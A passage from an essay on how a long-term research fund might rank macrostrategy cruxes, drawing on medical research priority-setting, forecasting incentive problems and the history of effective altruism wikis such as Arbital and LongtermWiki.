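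Arel raises two objections himself. Solving many secondary cruxes one by one might be more efficient, especially if deep reflection is unrealistic. Maximising value might also be the wrong goal for now, if humanity should first make itself safe. He replies that there may be far too many secondary cruxes to get right without some overarching process. He adds that humanity may not reach deep reflection by default before it makes hard-to-reverse choices, such as how to settle space or govern superintelligence, and that changing course may get harder as AI speeds things up.

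A reader on LessWrong objected that people already struggle to identify cruxes in many debates, and that sorting cruxes into two kinds doesn't make this easier. The reader also asked for an example.

The claim that deep reflection would secure the secondary cruxes is close to true by definition, because Arel defines deep reflection as a state in which humanity has already worked out the best strategy. The claim doesn't show how to reach that state, just as a fund that knows it needs a process for reliably picking the better project still has to find one. Avoiding existential catastrophe has a similar problem. If any large enough irreversible mistake counts as an existential catastrophe, avoiding them all means getting a long list of particular questions right.

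The claim that secondary questions can wait is more substantial, and whether it holds depends on when other people will settle those questions. Suppose there is a 30% chance that governments will permanently divide up the resources of space before anything like deep reflection begins. If they do, work on deep reflection will come too late to help with that question. Arel treats early lock-in as a reason to hurry towards reflection, but it is equally a reason to work on the choices that will be settled soonest. C1 matters here too, because the longer institutions last, the more of today's choices will still be in force when reflection begins.

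A question can also be secondary for humanity but decisive for a present choice. One of the trustees says her vote depends on whether it is good to create additional happy people. That question seems to be secondary in Arel's scheme because a wiser civilisation could answer it later, but the trustee has to vote now.

In practice, the scheme ranks very little. Project A would reduce the risk of extinction and project B might help a civilisation to reflect, so both serve primary cruxes and the fund still has to choose between them. The scheme does, sensibly, lower the priority of questions that nobody needs to answer for centuries. It also favours what Arel calls "meta-cruxes", which help to solve other cruxes, such as his own forum and automated macrostrategy research. These may be worth funding, but the case for them has to include their chance of success and their cost. Even if deep reflection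 were worth a thousand times as much as settling C1, a project with a negligible chance of bringing it about could still rank below a project on C1.

### How medicine sets research priorities

Health researchers have been ranking research questions for decades, and some have checked what happened afterwards. The James Lind Alliance (JLA), a British non-profit initiative established in 2003, brings patients, carers and health professionals together to choose questions. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues explain that it does this because there is some evidence that researchers often study different things from what these groups want studied.

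Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships*, describe the process:

1. Patients, carers and clinicians form a steering group with a JLA adviser.
2. They run a survey to gather questions.
3. They sort the answers into a long list of 40 to 70.
4. A second survey cuts this to between 20 and 30, and the group checks that research hasn't already answered them.
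5. A workshop agrees on a Top 10.
6. The group publishes both the short list and the Top 10.
7. It works with funders and researchers to get studies started.
8. It monitors what happens.

The JLA added the last two steps more recently, and they are less developed than the others. By 2026, it had supported more than two hundred of these partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland*.

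The other main method relies on scores. Igor Rudan led its development for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI). Rudan (2025), in *Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, counts more than 200 published exercises. The organisers first define the context, including the population, the disease and the date by which they want results. Dozens of experts then propose ideas, which the organisers merge into a list of perhaps 100 or 200. The experts judge each idea by five standard criteria:

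- whether research could answer the question
- whether the answer would lead to an effective intervention
- whether people could deliver, afford and sustain that intervention
- how much disease it could prevent
- whether it would make health more equal

Experts mostly answer yes or no, and can leave a criterion blank if they don't know enough. If 30 of 40 experts say yes, the idea scores 75% on that criterion. Its overall score is the average of its percentages on the five criteria. The first 50 exercises had an average of 86 ideas and 48 scorers each.

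Averaging makes the method easy to follow, but it can rank an unanswerable question above an answerable one. Suppose a question scores 0% for answerability, because research could never answer it, and 100% on the other four criteria. Its average is 80%, so it ranks above a question that scores 75% on all five. The priority rule would put the unanswerable question last, because the rule multiplies by the chance of success.

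As a partial remedy, CHNRI's designers let wider groups of stakeholders set a minimum score for each criterion. But exercises rarely used these thresholds, according to a paper reprinted in Yoshida's *Evaluation of the CHNRI Process for Setting Health Research Priorities* (2019). When they did, the groups typically set them at 25% to 30%, and almost every idea passed.

### Whether funders followed the lists

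Tatum, in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*, followed up 525 questions from JLA Top 10s. Funded research was under way or complete for 17% of them. Also counting steps such as a funder's commissioning brief raised the figure to 45%. Questions nearer the top of a list were more likely to get funded research, as were those that specified all four elements that clinical researchers ask for: the patients, the treatment, what to compare it with and the outcome to measure.

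These figures don't show that the lists caused the funding. A question about a well-defined treatment is easier to rank highly and easier to fund, whether or not it appears on a list. A fairer test would compare the questions that just made the Top 10 with those that just missed it. The data should exist, because partnerships also publish their short lists.

Staley and colleagues' interviews with 20 people who knew about 25 partnerships help to explain the low figure. They found that somebody usually had to turn a broad priority into a research question and match it with a suitable funder, and many partnerships had not planned for this work. Inviting funders to meetings wasn't enough, and working with them afterwards on a call for proposals seemed to help more. Funders said a JLA list was only one influence among many, including their own remit and budget.

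In the partnership on chronic Lyme disease, whose origin and treatment are contested, the patient organisation could not recruit any clinical researchers to its steering group. Seven years later, no British research had addressed the partnership's priorities. A network of children's emergency researchers in Britain and Ireland, whose members could do the research themselves, drew up its own list in 2015 with a Delphi procedure. The network reports in *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities* that it has since addressed most of the original priorities through studies at several hospitals. The JLA's lists now also have a more direct route to funding, because the National Institute for Health and Care Research, a British public funder, invites applications for studies that address them, according to Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting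 Partnerships (rolling call)*.

CHNRI's organisers tested their results on funders in 2009. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2016) reports that 16 representatives of funding organisations looked at 50 top priorities for preventing child deaths, ten for each of five causes. For each cause, they divided an imaginary $100 among the ten priorities according to what their organisations would probably fund. An even split would have given each priority $10. The averages ranged from $2.50 to $20.10, and only four priorities clearly stood out. All four were practical; one was to find out what stops people from using oral rehydration therapy properly. The funders also cared about criteria the researchers had not scored, including novelty, value for money and fit with their existing investments.

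A World Health Organization review reported higher uptake. In *Global newborn health research priorities identified in 2014*, Gupta, Rao and colleagues (2022) searched for studies of 20 priorities that the organisation had published eight years earlier, and judged uptake high for eight, moderate for eleven and low for one. This is hard to compare with Tatum's 17%, because they counted any adequate study in the world. The reviewers also came from the organisation that had set the priorities, and they had no comparison group. Yoshida found substantial potential for self-selection in earlier priority-setting exercises, with experts scoring questions in which they had a personal interest. Some of the uptake may therefore be studies that researchers were already planning.

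Rudan accepts that evaluators still need to compare the results with what would have happened without a priority-setting exercise. McGregor, Henderson and Kaldor (2014) similarly found too little published follow-up to judge the effects of priority-setting in low- and middle-income countries. The evidence shows that some listed questions attract research, but not how many would have attracted it anyway.

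### What a long-term fund could borrow

The most useful lesson is to involve the research funder before making the list, and to agree on what the funder will do with it. The Unjournal's Pivotal Questions project already starts from organisations' own decisions. A macrostrategy fund has an advantage here if its trustees both rank the questions and control the money. The fund could also check for existing answers, publish a short list and finally record what happened, as the JLA does. Tatum's results suggest that it is worth taking time to turn a broad crux into a specific question, although the rewording can lose part of the belief.

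The scores themselves transfer less well to macrostrategy. Most of the first 50 CHNRI exercises used a ten-year horizon, and only three used a longer one. Short horizons favoured research on delivering existing treatments, while horizons of 20 or 30 years favoured research aimed at new discoveries. Changing the horizon therefore changes the ranking even within medicine, and macrostrategy has much longer horizons.

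Expert judgement is also less reliable outside the experts' own field. Rudan describes experiments in which about 200 people with the same specialism answered questions with exact numerical answers. Their average was close to the truth in their own field, less accurate on general knowledge and entirely inaccurate in an unrelated specialism. Nobody is an expert in that sense on how institutions will fare by 2300. Adding more scorers wouldn't solve this, because even a stable ranking may only reflect a mistake the experts share. Rudan reports that rankings become stable with about 45 to 55 experts, but Yoshida's analyses gave such varied results that she declined to recommend any number.

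Medical researchers can also ask patients what they need, while a macrostrategy fund can't ask the people of 2300. And people broadly agree that fewer deaths and less illness would be better, whereas macrostrategy researchers often disagree about what to aim for.

### Whose credences and values

The figures for C1 and C3 belong to one trustee. Suppose a second trustee agrees with her except that he gives C1 only a 5% chance. A third shares the first trustee's credences but gives B's benefits only 40% as much weight, because she cares less about how well a surviving civilisation is governed. All three would vote for A today, but the two studies are worth different amounts to them:

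| Trustee | Study of C1 | Study of C3 |
|---|---|---|
| First: 30% on C1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Second: 5% on C1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Third: 30% on C1, but B counts for less | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The second trustee would study C1, because B is so unattractive to him that even a low risk of extinction wouldn't make him switch. The average puts C3 first, although only one of the three would gain anything from studying it. Averaging also assumes that a unit of value means the same to each of them, which is doubtful for the third.

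Learning either answer alone wouldn't change the third trustee's vote, but she would switch to B if she learned both that institutions last and that extinction risk is low. Knowing both answers would be worth 0.36 to her, and a ranking of single cruxes leaves out this value.

Differences in values don't always matter this much. In some CHNRI exercises, a wider group ranked the five criteria by importance, and the scores were then weighted to match. A criterion's weight is 3 (the average rank if everyone valued the criteria equally) divided by its actual average rank, so an average rank of 2.47 gives a weight of 1.21. This raised the weight on equality by 30% in an exercise on child health in South Africa and lowered it by 9% in one on mental health. But the South African weights left the same 20 ideas at the top, and in an Indian exercise on diseases that spread from animals, the top 15 stayed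 the same.

It is therefore worth calculating whether different weights would change a ranking before arguing about the weights. But the criteria in these exercises all pointed towards better health. In macrostrategy, two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same answer, as the trustee and her colleague do about lasting institutions.

When the disagreement does change the order, the fund can publish a separate ranking for each worldview. A CHNRI exercise on medication safety set a precedent by producing separate priorities for rich countries and for low- and middle-income ones. The fund could start with studies that come near the top of several rankings, then divide the rest of its budget among the worldviews. A worldview held by only a few contributors would then have some influence without needing majority support. Someone still has to decide which worldviews get a ranking and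 how much money each one receives.

Another approach is to look for options that do well under most answers. A third project, for example, might be worth 9 whether or not institutions last and whatever the risk of extinction. The first trustee expects 10 from A, so by choosing the safer project she would give up 1 on average but avoid getting only 6 if the risk turns out to be low. That might be reasonable if the trustees can't agree on the odds. However, the project is only known to be safe against the answers someone thought to include.

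### Considerations nobody has listed

People can only rate what somebody has written down. Bostrom's advice to keep looking for missing considerations implies that part of a research budget should go to that search, even though people can't rate the search in the usual way.

Suppose a search costs as much as one of the two studies and has a 5% chance of finding something that would make the trustee switch projects, with an average gain of 12 if it does. The search would then be worth 0.60, more than either study. But these numbers are guesses about something nobody has thought of, and with a 1% chance the search would be worth only 0.12.

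Contributors' submissions provide a little evidence of how many cruxes remain unnamed. Rudan and his colleagues observed that each additional expert is less likely to propose a new idea. The first 50 CHNRI exercises collected about 10,000 ideas and scored 4,282, after the organisers merged duplicates and discarded poorly framed ones. Statisticians who estimate how many species remain undiscovered use a rule that applies here. If 30 of 200 submissions are cruxes that only one person named, the next submission has about a 15% chance of being new. If that chance falls to 2%, asking more people from the same fields will probably find little. The rule doesn't account for ideas that would only occur to someone from another field, so a low figure may be a reason to ask different people.

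One reply to Bostrom is that unknown considerations are as likely to favour A as B, so they cancel out. That is a fair reason to ignore them in today's vote, unless there is some evidence about which way they point. But searching for them can still be worthwhile, because the trustee can switch to B if she finds something that strongly favours it, and otherwise keep A.

The worry that a search never ends is harder to answer. Each step on Bostrom's ladder reversed the one before, and the fund might let good opportunities pass while it waited for the next reversal. A search can also do harm if people give too much weight to a striking new argument before anyone has tested it. Both problems suggest giving the search a limited share of the budget and still funding projects in the meantime, especially ones the fund could later stop.

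A fund might start by spending a tenth of its research budget on looking for new cruxes, though no evidence supports that exact share. It could spend some of that money on critics and people from other fields, and record each year how many new entries changed somebody's vote or research plan. If several years of searching this widely changed no votes or plans, the fund could move most of the money to the cruxes it already knows about.

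## Why people contribute, and why most such projects are abandoned

A fund deciding how to spend its research budget needs cruxes to choose among, but the people who write them down usually get nothing for it. Several wikis and debate platforms have asked researchers to do this work. Most received few contributions or lasted only while a few people did nearly everything.

### Who bears the cost of an entry

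Suppose the trustee's entry on C1 (lasting institutions) takes her six hours, including the sources and conditional forecasts. If thirty colleagues each save half an hour by reading it, they save 15 hours between them. The group is nine hours better off, but she has lost six hours, because she already knew what she thought. If all 31 people wrote such an entry, each would spend six hours and save 15. But each would do better still by reading the other thirty entries and writing none, which economists call a public goods problem.

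Writing an entry also exposes its author to being proved wrong. If she writes that C1 is 60% likely and that a "no" from the historians would lower this to 45%, a colleague can check in 2028, whereas nobody can refute a vague remark that institutions matter. Her precision makes the entry more useful to other people but riskier for her, especially if those people will later judge her grant applications.

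Maintaining entries is even less rewarding than adding them. Suppose each of 300 entries has a 20% chance of going out of date each year. After three years without maintenance, about 49% will be out of date, and readers won't know which. Checking every entry once a year, at half an hour each, would take 150 hours. Most checks would find nothing to change and so produce no visible result, while a new forum post carries its author's name and attracts comments.

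### Contributors' own reasons

A former editor of the Lithuanian Wikipedia found editing a wiki about effective altruism much less appealing than posting on the EA Forum. The editor expected no feedback on wiki edits, didn't know who would read the pages, and thought no reader would notice who had written them. The work would therefore do nothing for the editor's career or reputation, and nobody would bring it up at a conference. None of these problems applied to forum posts.

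It hadn't applied to the Lithuanian Wikipedia either, although that was also a wiki. The editor could see how many people read each page and knew that administrators watched the list of recent changes. Editors gave one another small awards and competed to have a new article featured on the front page. The editor doubted that a small wiki could grow large enough for such things to work, and worried that if it did, people might spend too much time editing when they could do more good elsewhere.

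Another account comes from someone invited in 2016 to write mathematical explanations for Arbital, a platform intended as a successor to Wikipedia. This person found it almost too easy to answer questions on a mathematics question-and-answer site, where they could address a particular asker's confusion and quickly receive thanks and upvotes. Arbital's writers had to choose a topic and imagine an audience. Because its explanations were modular, they also depended on other people's pages, which they hadn't checked. The invited writer said they would think about it, but made only a few minor edits. They later admitted feeling some pressure to sound enthusiastic, which suggests that an editor should discount promises to contribute.

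Habit also affects whether people contribute. One EA Forum user said they visited the site either to read a few posts or to publish one, and that the wiki didn't fit into either kind of visit.

A collection of cruxes could copy the question-and-answer site by having contributors answer questions from particular people. A funder who asks the trustee "what would make you switch to project A?" has a reason to care about the answer, whereas someone who responds to an invitation to "add your cruxes" is writing for no particular reader. The drawback is that the collection would then cover only what funders thought to ask.

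### Why forecasting scores don't solve this

Forecasting platforms motivate people with scores, prizes and rankings. A scoring rule, such as the logarithmic score, is "proper" if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. But such a rule can't be applied until the answer is known, which for the trustee's 60% on C1 won't be until 2300.

Promising to pay a forecaster later doesn't help much. At 5% interest, $1,000 paid in fifty years is worth about $87 today, and $1,000 paid in 2300 is worth less than a fifth of a cent. A forecaster who correctly predicts extinction can never collect at all.

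Even on short questions, rewards can encourage the wrong behaviour. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) found that Good Judgment Open, a large forecasting site, did not use a proper scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their true probabilities. They also found that Metaculus tournaments discouraged people from sharing information and encouraged them to distort their probabilities to win prizes.

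A contest with one question and one $1,000 prize shows the distortion. Ten forecasters all think an event is 70% likely, and nine of them say so. If the tenth also says 70%, they tie and she can expect $100. If she says 99%, she wins outright whenever the event happens, so she can expect $700. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (2020), a post that Sempere co-wrote, points out that trying to finish among the top few is different from trying to be accurate. The difference matters more when there are few questions, because one lucky extreme forecast can decide the ranking. It can persist in long tournaments, where the best forecaster can sometimes improve her chance of winning by reporting more moderate probabilities than she believes.

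These incentives can have an effect without anyone setting out to cheat. If people who happen to make extreme forecasts keep winning, newcomers will copy them.

One fix is to choose the winner by lottery, with better odds for forecasters who have better proper scores. With the right formula, each forecaster maximises her chance of winning by being honest. But if her chance also rises when others do badly, she still has a reason not to help them.

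### CSET-Foretell and the reward for silence

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, ran a forecasting platform called Foretell. After the first season, the best forecasters became "Pros". Their scores depended on how much they beat the crowd, and they could lose their place if they did worse.

Suppose a Pro discovers a fact that raises her credence in some event from 40% to 80%, while the crowd stays at 40%. Using squared error, where lower is better, and taking her 80% as correct:

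- Her expected error is 0.80 × 0.20² + 0.20 × 0.80² = 0.16.
- The crowd's expected error is 0.80 × 0.60² + 0.20 × 0.40² = 0.32.

She can expect to beat the crowd by 0.16. If she posts the fact and everyone moves to 80%, the crowd's expected error halves and her advantage falls to zero. The more her comment would help the platform, the more of her advantage she would lose by posting it.

When people pointed this out in 2021, CSET-Foretell appealed to its forecasters' goodwill. The appeal seems to have worked to some extent, because participants began to share more of their reasoning. The evidence is one observation from people who took part, without a comparison group, but it suggests that a small group with a sense of common purpose won't always follow its financial incentives.

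Contributors to a collection of cruxes have to share their reasons, because readers need them to test the beliefs. Some secrecy is tolerable on a forecasting site run mainly to produce an accurate number. An editor who wants to score contributors against the group should therefore use the group's forecast from before each contributor posted, so that contributors don't lower their own scores by persuading others. In the example, the Pro would keep her advantage of 0.16 after sharing the fact. Contributors might still hold back information they hoped to use on a related question.

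### Pay, prizes and names

Paying contributors is the only reliable way to get dull jobs done, such as checking old entries. But people paid by the entry have a reason to split one crux into five, and people paid by the hour have to be trusted or supervised. The pay also stops when the funder loses interest. American defence and intelligence agencies began about a dozen forecasting projects between 2008 and 2018. Some worked well, but nearly all had ended by 2021, several because they had lost support inside the government.

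Prizes cost less and can attract people an editor has never heard of, but they mostly reward a single burst of effort. A prize for the best new crux gives nobody a reason to correct last year's winner. A funder could instead make upkeep part of a grant. One EA Forum user suggested requiring grantees to add their results to the wiki before the grant counts as finished. Under that rule, the fund's historians would have to update the entry on C1 as well as deliver their report. Entries unrelated to any grant would still need another source of upkeep.

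Named authorship gives contributors credit, the motive that already leads people to write forum posts. LessWrong has tried two versions. It used to let readers vote on individual wiki edits so that good editors would earn credit, but *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, a 2025 announcement, says this "didn't quite work out". Readers can now "like" a whole page, which affects where the page is listed but not its authors' scores.

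The other version is the "lens", a separate account of the same topic that appears as a tab beside the existing one. In the discussion below the announcement, a defender of lenses explained that people who think they could write a much better page often don't try, because the previous author is likely to want the changes reversed. With lenses, they can add their own version without changing the old one, and the more popular version appears first.

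Lenses suit cruxes because each entry already records one person's belief and conclusion. They wouldn't solve the upkeep problem, because three authors would have to update three versions. Signing an entry also increases a contributor's risk of being shown wrong in public, so someone with an unpopular view may prefer an anonymous Delphi panel.

### Scoring people before the answer arrives

CSET dealt with distant questions partly by replacing them with closer ones. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020), it broke large scenarios down into things that forecasters could predict in the near term, such as the level of trade between the United States and China and the size of the Defense Department's AI grants. Foretell's 1,000 members could be scored on these within months. But nobody is scored on judging whether a fall in trade signals the larger scenario.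 Similarly, the trustee could earn a good score for forecasting the historians' report and still be quite wrong about what the report implies for 2300.

People can also be scored against later forecasts. The forecasting company Hypermind tried this with a $30,000 prize pool for predictions about COVID-19 vaccination by 2029. It asked the same question every year and rewarded people whose forecasts were close to the crowd's forecast a year later, with larger rewards as the deadline approached. This method works if the crowd learns steadily, but it penalizes a forecaster who is right ten years before everybody else.

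Peer prediction is designed to reward honest reports when the right answer will never be known. Suppose Ana and Ben separately read a study for a collection and report whether it is sound. From past experience, 90% of such studies are sound, and each reader's private impression is right 80% of the time.

The obvious scheme, which pays Ana and Ben when they agree, can encourage them to hide their impressions. Suppose the study seems flawed to Ana. Since most studies are sound, there is still a 69% chance that this one is, and a 62% chance that it will seem sound to Ben. She is therefore more likely to match him by saying "sound".

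Peer prediction changes what each report is worth:

1. The organiser treats a report of "flawed" as a forecast that Ben has a 62% chance of saying "sound".
2. The organiser treats a report of "sound" as a forecast of 78%, which is what Ana would expect if she had found nothing wrong.
3. Once Ben has reported, the organiser applies a proper score to Ana's forecast.

Ana really does expect a 62% chance that Ben will report "sound", so she gets a better expected score by honestly reporting "flawed". Her expected squared error is 0.237 if she is honest and 0.265 if she isn't. The organiser scores Ben against Ana in the same way, and never needs to learn whether the study was sound.

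The scheme assumes that Ben is honest too. If Ana and Ben both always say "sound" without reading anything, each will have an error of only 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 if both are honest. They therefore score better by not reading, as long as they can coordinate. The organiser also has to know the 90% and 80% figures, and for a question such as whether institutions will last until 2300, there is no past experience to take them from. And if Ana and Ben both rely on the same prominent researcher, their answers will match even if she is wrong.

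In a related method, each person gives an answer and guesses what others will answer. The winning answer is the one that proves more popular than people expected. If 65% of people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but on average they expected 75% to say so, "no" wins. That is correct, since the capital is Harrisburg, and the people who know this also know that many others don't. An editor could ask contributors whether a crux would change their conclusion, and what share of their colleagues would say yes. A crux that matters to more people than expected would be worth discussing. But on open questions, a minority that believes it has inside knowledge may be mistaken.

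### Arbital

Arbital was the most ambitious of these projects. Yudkowsky proposed it to a programmer in 2014. The programmer looked into earlier attempts to organise knowledge online, found that basically all of them were dead, and at first declined. The two started work in January 2015. They planned to solve online explanation first, then debate, notifications, rating and finally user scoring.

By the end of 2015 they had a private version for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked. His colleagues took many months to start using it. In 2016 a larger team turned to intuitive explanations of mathematics, which people were mostly enthusiastic about reading rather than writing. At its height, the site had about a dozen regular contributors, who wrote a few pages a week, and between 50 and 200 readers a day. Most of those readers arrived through Yudkowsky's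 old guide to Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The team raised $300,000 that August, which paid for more software but didn't attract more writers.

The team then rebuilt the site around something close to a crux collection. People would blog on Arbital and create a page for each claim they discussed, readers would give the claim a probability, and other bloggers could reuse it. The programmer eventually decided that almost nobody would do the work needed for the better debates nearly everyone wanted, particularly without credit. He said he wasn't willing to do the writing either. The team split up in 2017, and his attempt to turn Arbital into a blogging network ended in burnout.

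He thought they should have looked for users much sooner. Readers of his account were harsher, and some pointed out that Arbital had stayed largely invitation-only, so it never really tested whether the public would contribute. Others said the team could have measured demand with little effort before building so much. Arbital is therefore good evidence that people praise projects they won't work on, but weaker evidence about how much people would contribute to a simple collection open to everyone.

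Much of the writing on Arbital outlived the platform. Yudkowsky alone had written about a quarter of a million words. By the time the LessWrong team imported the content in February 2025, Arbital's pages loaded slowly and nobody could log in. *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* suggests that the articles had fewer readers than they deserved, perhaps because the platform never became popular.

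### EA Concepts and PriorityWiki

In *A new reference site*, Cotton-Barratt (2016) launched EA Concepts on behalf of the research team at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). The site was meant to give newcomers a starting point and everyone else a place to look up important ideas. It had paid staff and an established organisation behind it, but CEA later dropped it because of the time and energy needed to create and maintain it, according to *Our plans for hosting an EA wiki on the Forum*.

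PriorityWiki was created by the research group Rethink Priorities, then part of the non-profit Rethink Charity. The journalist Ben Paynter explained that donors who wanted to compare the world's problems had no single place to find the research. *Announcing PriorityWiki* describes an encyclopedia that anyone could edit, sorted by cause and by intervention. Its founders had already added links to work by organisations such as GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, so contributors didn't have to start from nothing. Someone who later searched for a wiki on effective altruism found mostly broken links to an older one, and found that PriorityWiki was almost empty.

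### The EA Forum Wiki

CEA's next attempt built on the tags that people already used to sort EA Forum posts by topic. CEA turned many of these tags into wiki articles. Pablo Stafforini wrote and edited the articles with two grants from the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that serve the effective altruism community. The grants were $17,000 and then $34,200, part of which paid for a research assistant.

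By September 2021 the wiki had about 115,000 words. Stafforini had written 65,000 of them, another 32,000 came from EA Concepts, and volunteers had written 18,000. Edits were even more concentrated. Among the people mentioned in connection with an "editing festival" for volunteers, Stafforini had made 2,142 edits, Michael Aird, who compiled the list of questions for longtermists, had made 734, and the next most active person had made 49.

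Stafforini and an adviser to the fund commissioned an external review, which took about $4,000 of staff time. The reviewer estimated that people spent roughly as many hours reading the wiki in a year as Stafforini spent working on it. That is a poor return if most readers were less experienced than he was. But reading time is a doubtful measure, because someone can find the right article after twenty seconds on a page, and several users said they valued the lists of tagged posts more than the text. The festival had brought in few lasting editors. Readers had been able to vote on edits for some time, and Stafforini was surprised that this hadn't made people more active.

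The reviewer concluded that the wiki was probably worth funding, mainly for its future usefulness, but that Stafforini could be doing something more ambitious. Although he was paid, Stafforini had also cut his hours for a while, perhaps partly because he felt that people didn't appreciate the work. The wiki is still online and is the source of one of the definitions of a crux discussed earlier.

### What the survivors had in common

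The planning documents for LongtermWiki, a newer project, list four lessons from this history: paid contributors do better than volunteers, narrow projects do better than comprehensive ones, a wiki inside an existing platform does better than a separate site, and a single person has to be responsible for the content. For the first two lessons, they cite Stampy, a collection of answers to common questions about AI safety, which used a paid fellowship to get answers written.

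Some of the other cases support these lessons better than others. LessWrong is a useful comparison because it has had two wikis. A fund manager included the old one in a list of similar projects that seemed to have failed. The new one is tied to the site's tags and appears in the site's feed of recent activity. By 2025 it was in good enough shape to take in Arbital's pages.

| Project | Who wrote most of it | Built into a busy site? | What happened |
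|---|---|---|---|
| Arbital | A few enthusiasts | No | Discontinued in 2017 |
| EA Concepts | CEA staff | No | CEA dropped it |
| PriorityWiki | Its founders | No | Almost empty |
| Old LessWrong wiki | Volunteers | Only loosely | Replaced |
| New LessWrong wiki | Mostly volunteers | Yes | Still in use |
| EA Forum Wiki | A paid editor | Yes | Still online |

Being part of a busy site fits all six cases. Pay doesn't fit them all, because EA Concepts had paid staff and the new LessWrong wiki has mostly relied on volunteers. A responsible editor may be necessary, but Yudkowsky was clearly responsible for Arbital's early version, and the team complained mainly that they couldn't proceed without him. Narrow scope is hard to judge, since both surviving wikis cover every topic their forums discuss.

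With only six cases, though, a feature could match survival by chance. If two of the six projects happen to have a feature that has no effect on survival, the probability that they are the two survivors is 1 in 15. Someone who checked ten such features would have about an even chance of finding at least one that fits perfectly. The two survivors are also the most recent projects, so they have had less time to fail, and they serve larger communities than the earlier ones did. Because they share software and ideas, they hardly count as separate cases.

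Wikipedia is an exception to most of the lessons, with unpaid writers, enormous scope and no single editor. An early member of its Czech edition argued that outsiders misunderstand why it works, and that a dedicated community with its own hierarchy, rewards and positions of power writes most of the content, while passing readers write hardly any. A field of a few hundred macrostrategy researchers probably can't support such a community, but it can put its cruxes where those researchers already read and write, for example by letting them attach an entry to a forum post they were going to publish anyway.

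### LongtermWiki and machine writing

If the main obstacle is that nobody wants to write and update the pages, language models might remove it. LongtermWiki, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), is trying this by having models write all its content, mostly through Anthropic's Claude Code. It covers AI risks, organisations and possible responses, and includes roughly 50 cruxes and the positions of about 30 experts. In early 2026, its developer described it as experimental and said that pages might move and terms might be inconsistent.

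The writing is cheap. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 and a better one perhaps $10 to $30. At $30, a 2,100-word page costs about 1.4 cents a word. The EA Forum Wiki's grants equal about 62 cents for each word that didn't come from EA Concepts, though they also paid for other editorial work.

It is much less clear whether readers can rely on the results. The developer warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may well be Claude's guess. The quality scores also come only from a language model. LongtermWiki's page estimating its own impact scores 7 for rigour, apparently out of ten, but its records show no external links or footnotes. The page's argument depends on figures for how donors and readers of career advice behave, and anyone checking those figures would have to find them from labels such as "GiveWell surveys". The preview of the page about LessWrong displays a quality of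 44 out of 100, which readers could easily take as a rating of the forum rather than the page.

The impact page estimates the project's value at $100,000 to $500,000 a year, down from $15 million to $40 million in an earlier document. Two full-time staff would cost $400,000, so the project would pay for itself only near the top of the new range. Most of the reduction comes from doubt that better information changes what people do.

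In this model, the clearest benefit is to new researchers. It assumes that the wiki would save 40 to 80 of them about six weeks each a year, at $8,000 a month, and that half of this saving would have happened anyway. That gives $240,000 to $480,000. For funders, the model assumes that the wiki reaches those responsible for $30 million to $60 million, changes 3% of their decisions and improves those decisions by 20%, which gives roughly $200,000 to $400,000. The 3% figure is the share of donors who choose charities based on research into effectiveness, and a handful of professional AI safety funders may behave quite differently. The central figures for the separate benefits add up to $625,000, and the model then lowers the total for uncertainty and optimism without showing how.

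LongtermWiki also rates its own cruxes on that page. It gives a 20% chance that information changes funders' behaviour and a 50% chance that the project can maintain its quality. If it can't, its value is expected to decay over two to three years.

The work of upkeep may help explain why. The impact page is due for an update every 21 days. On that schedule, 50 cruxes would need about 870 updates a year. If each update cost as much as a basic page, generating them would cost between $2,600 and $5,200. If a person spent 15 minutes checking each one, that would take about 217 hours. Models can speed up the checking by flagging changed sources or broken links, but someone still has to decide whether a new paper bears on an expert's crux. The project planned to spend about 10% of its effort on keeping pages current and about 25% on its graph of cruxes. It also acknowledges that crux mapping has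 no clear success to point to. The project is a separate site with a broad scope, which goes against two of the lessons it drew from earlier projects.

Like any crux taken from published texts, a machine-written one may not be a belief on which the expert's conclusion really depends. One remedy would be for QURI to send each of the 30 experts a draft of their cruxes and ask for corrections. People who won't write a page from scratch will often correct one that is wrong, and they should be especially likely to correct a page that misstates their own view. QURI could ask again a year later and count the replies to see whether the experts were willing to help with upkeep.
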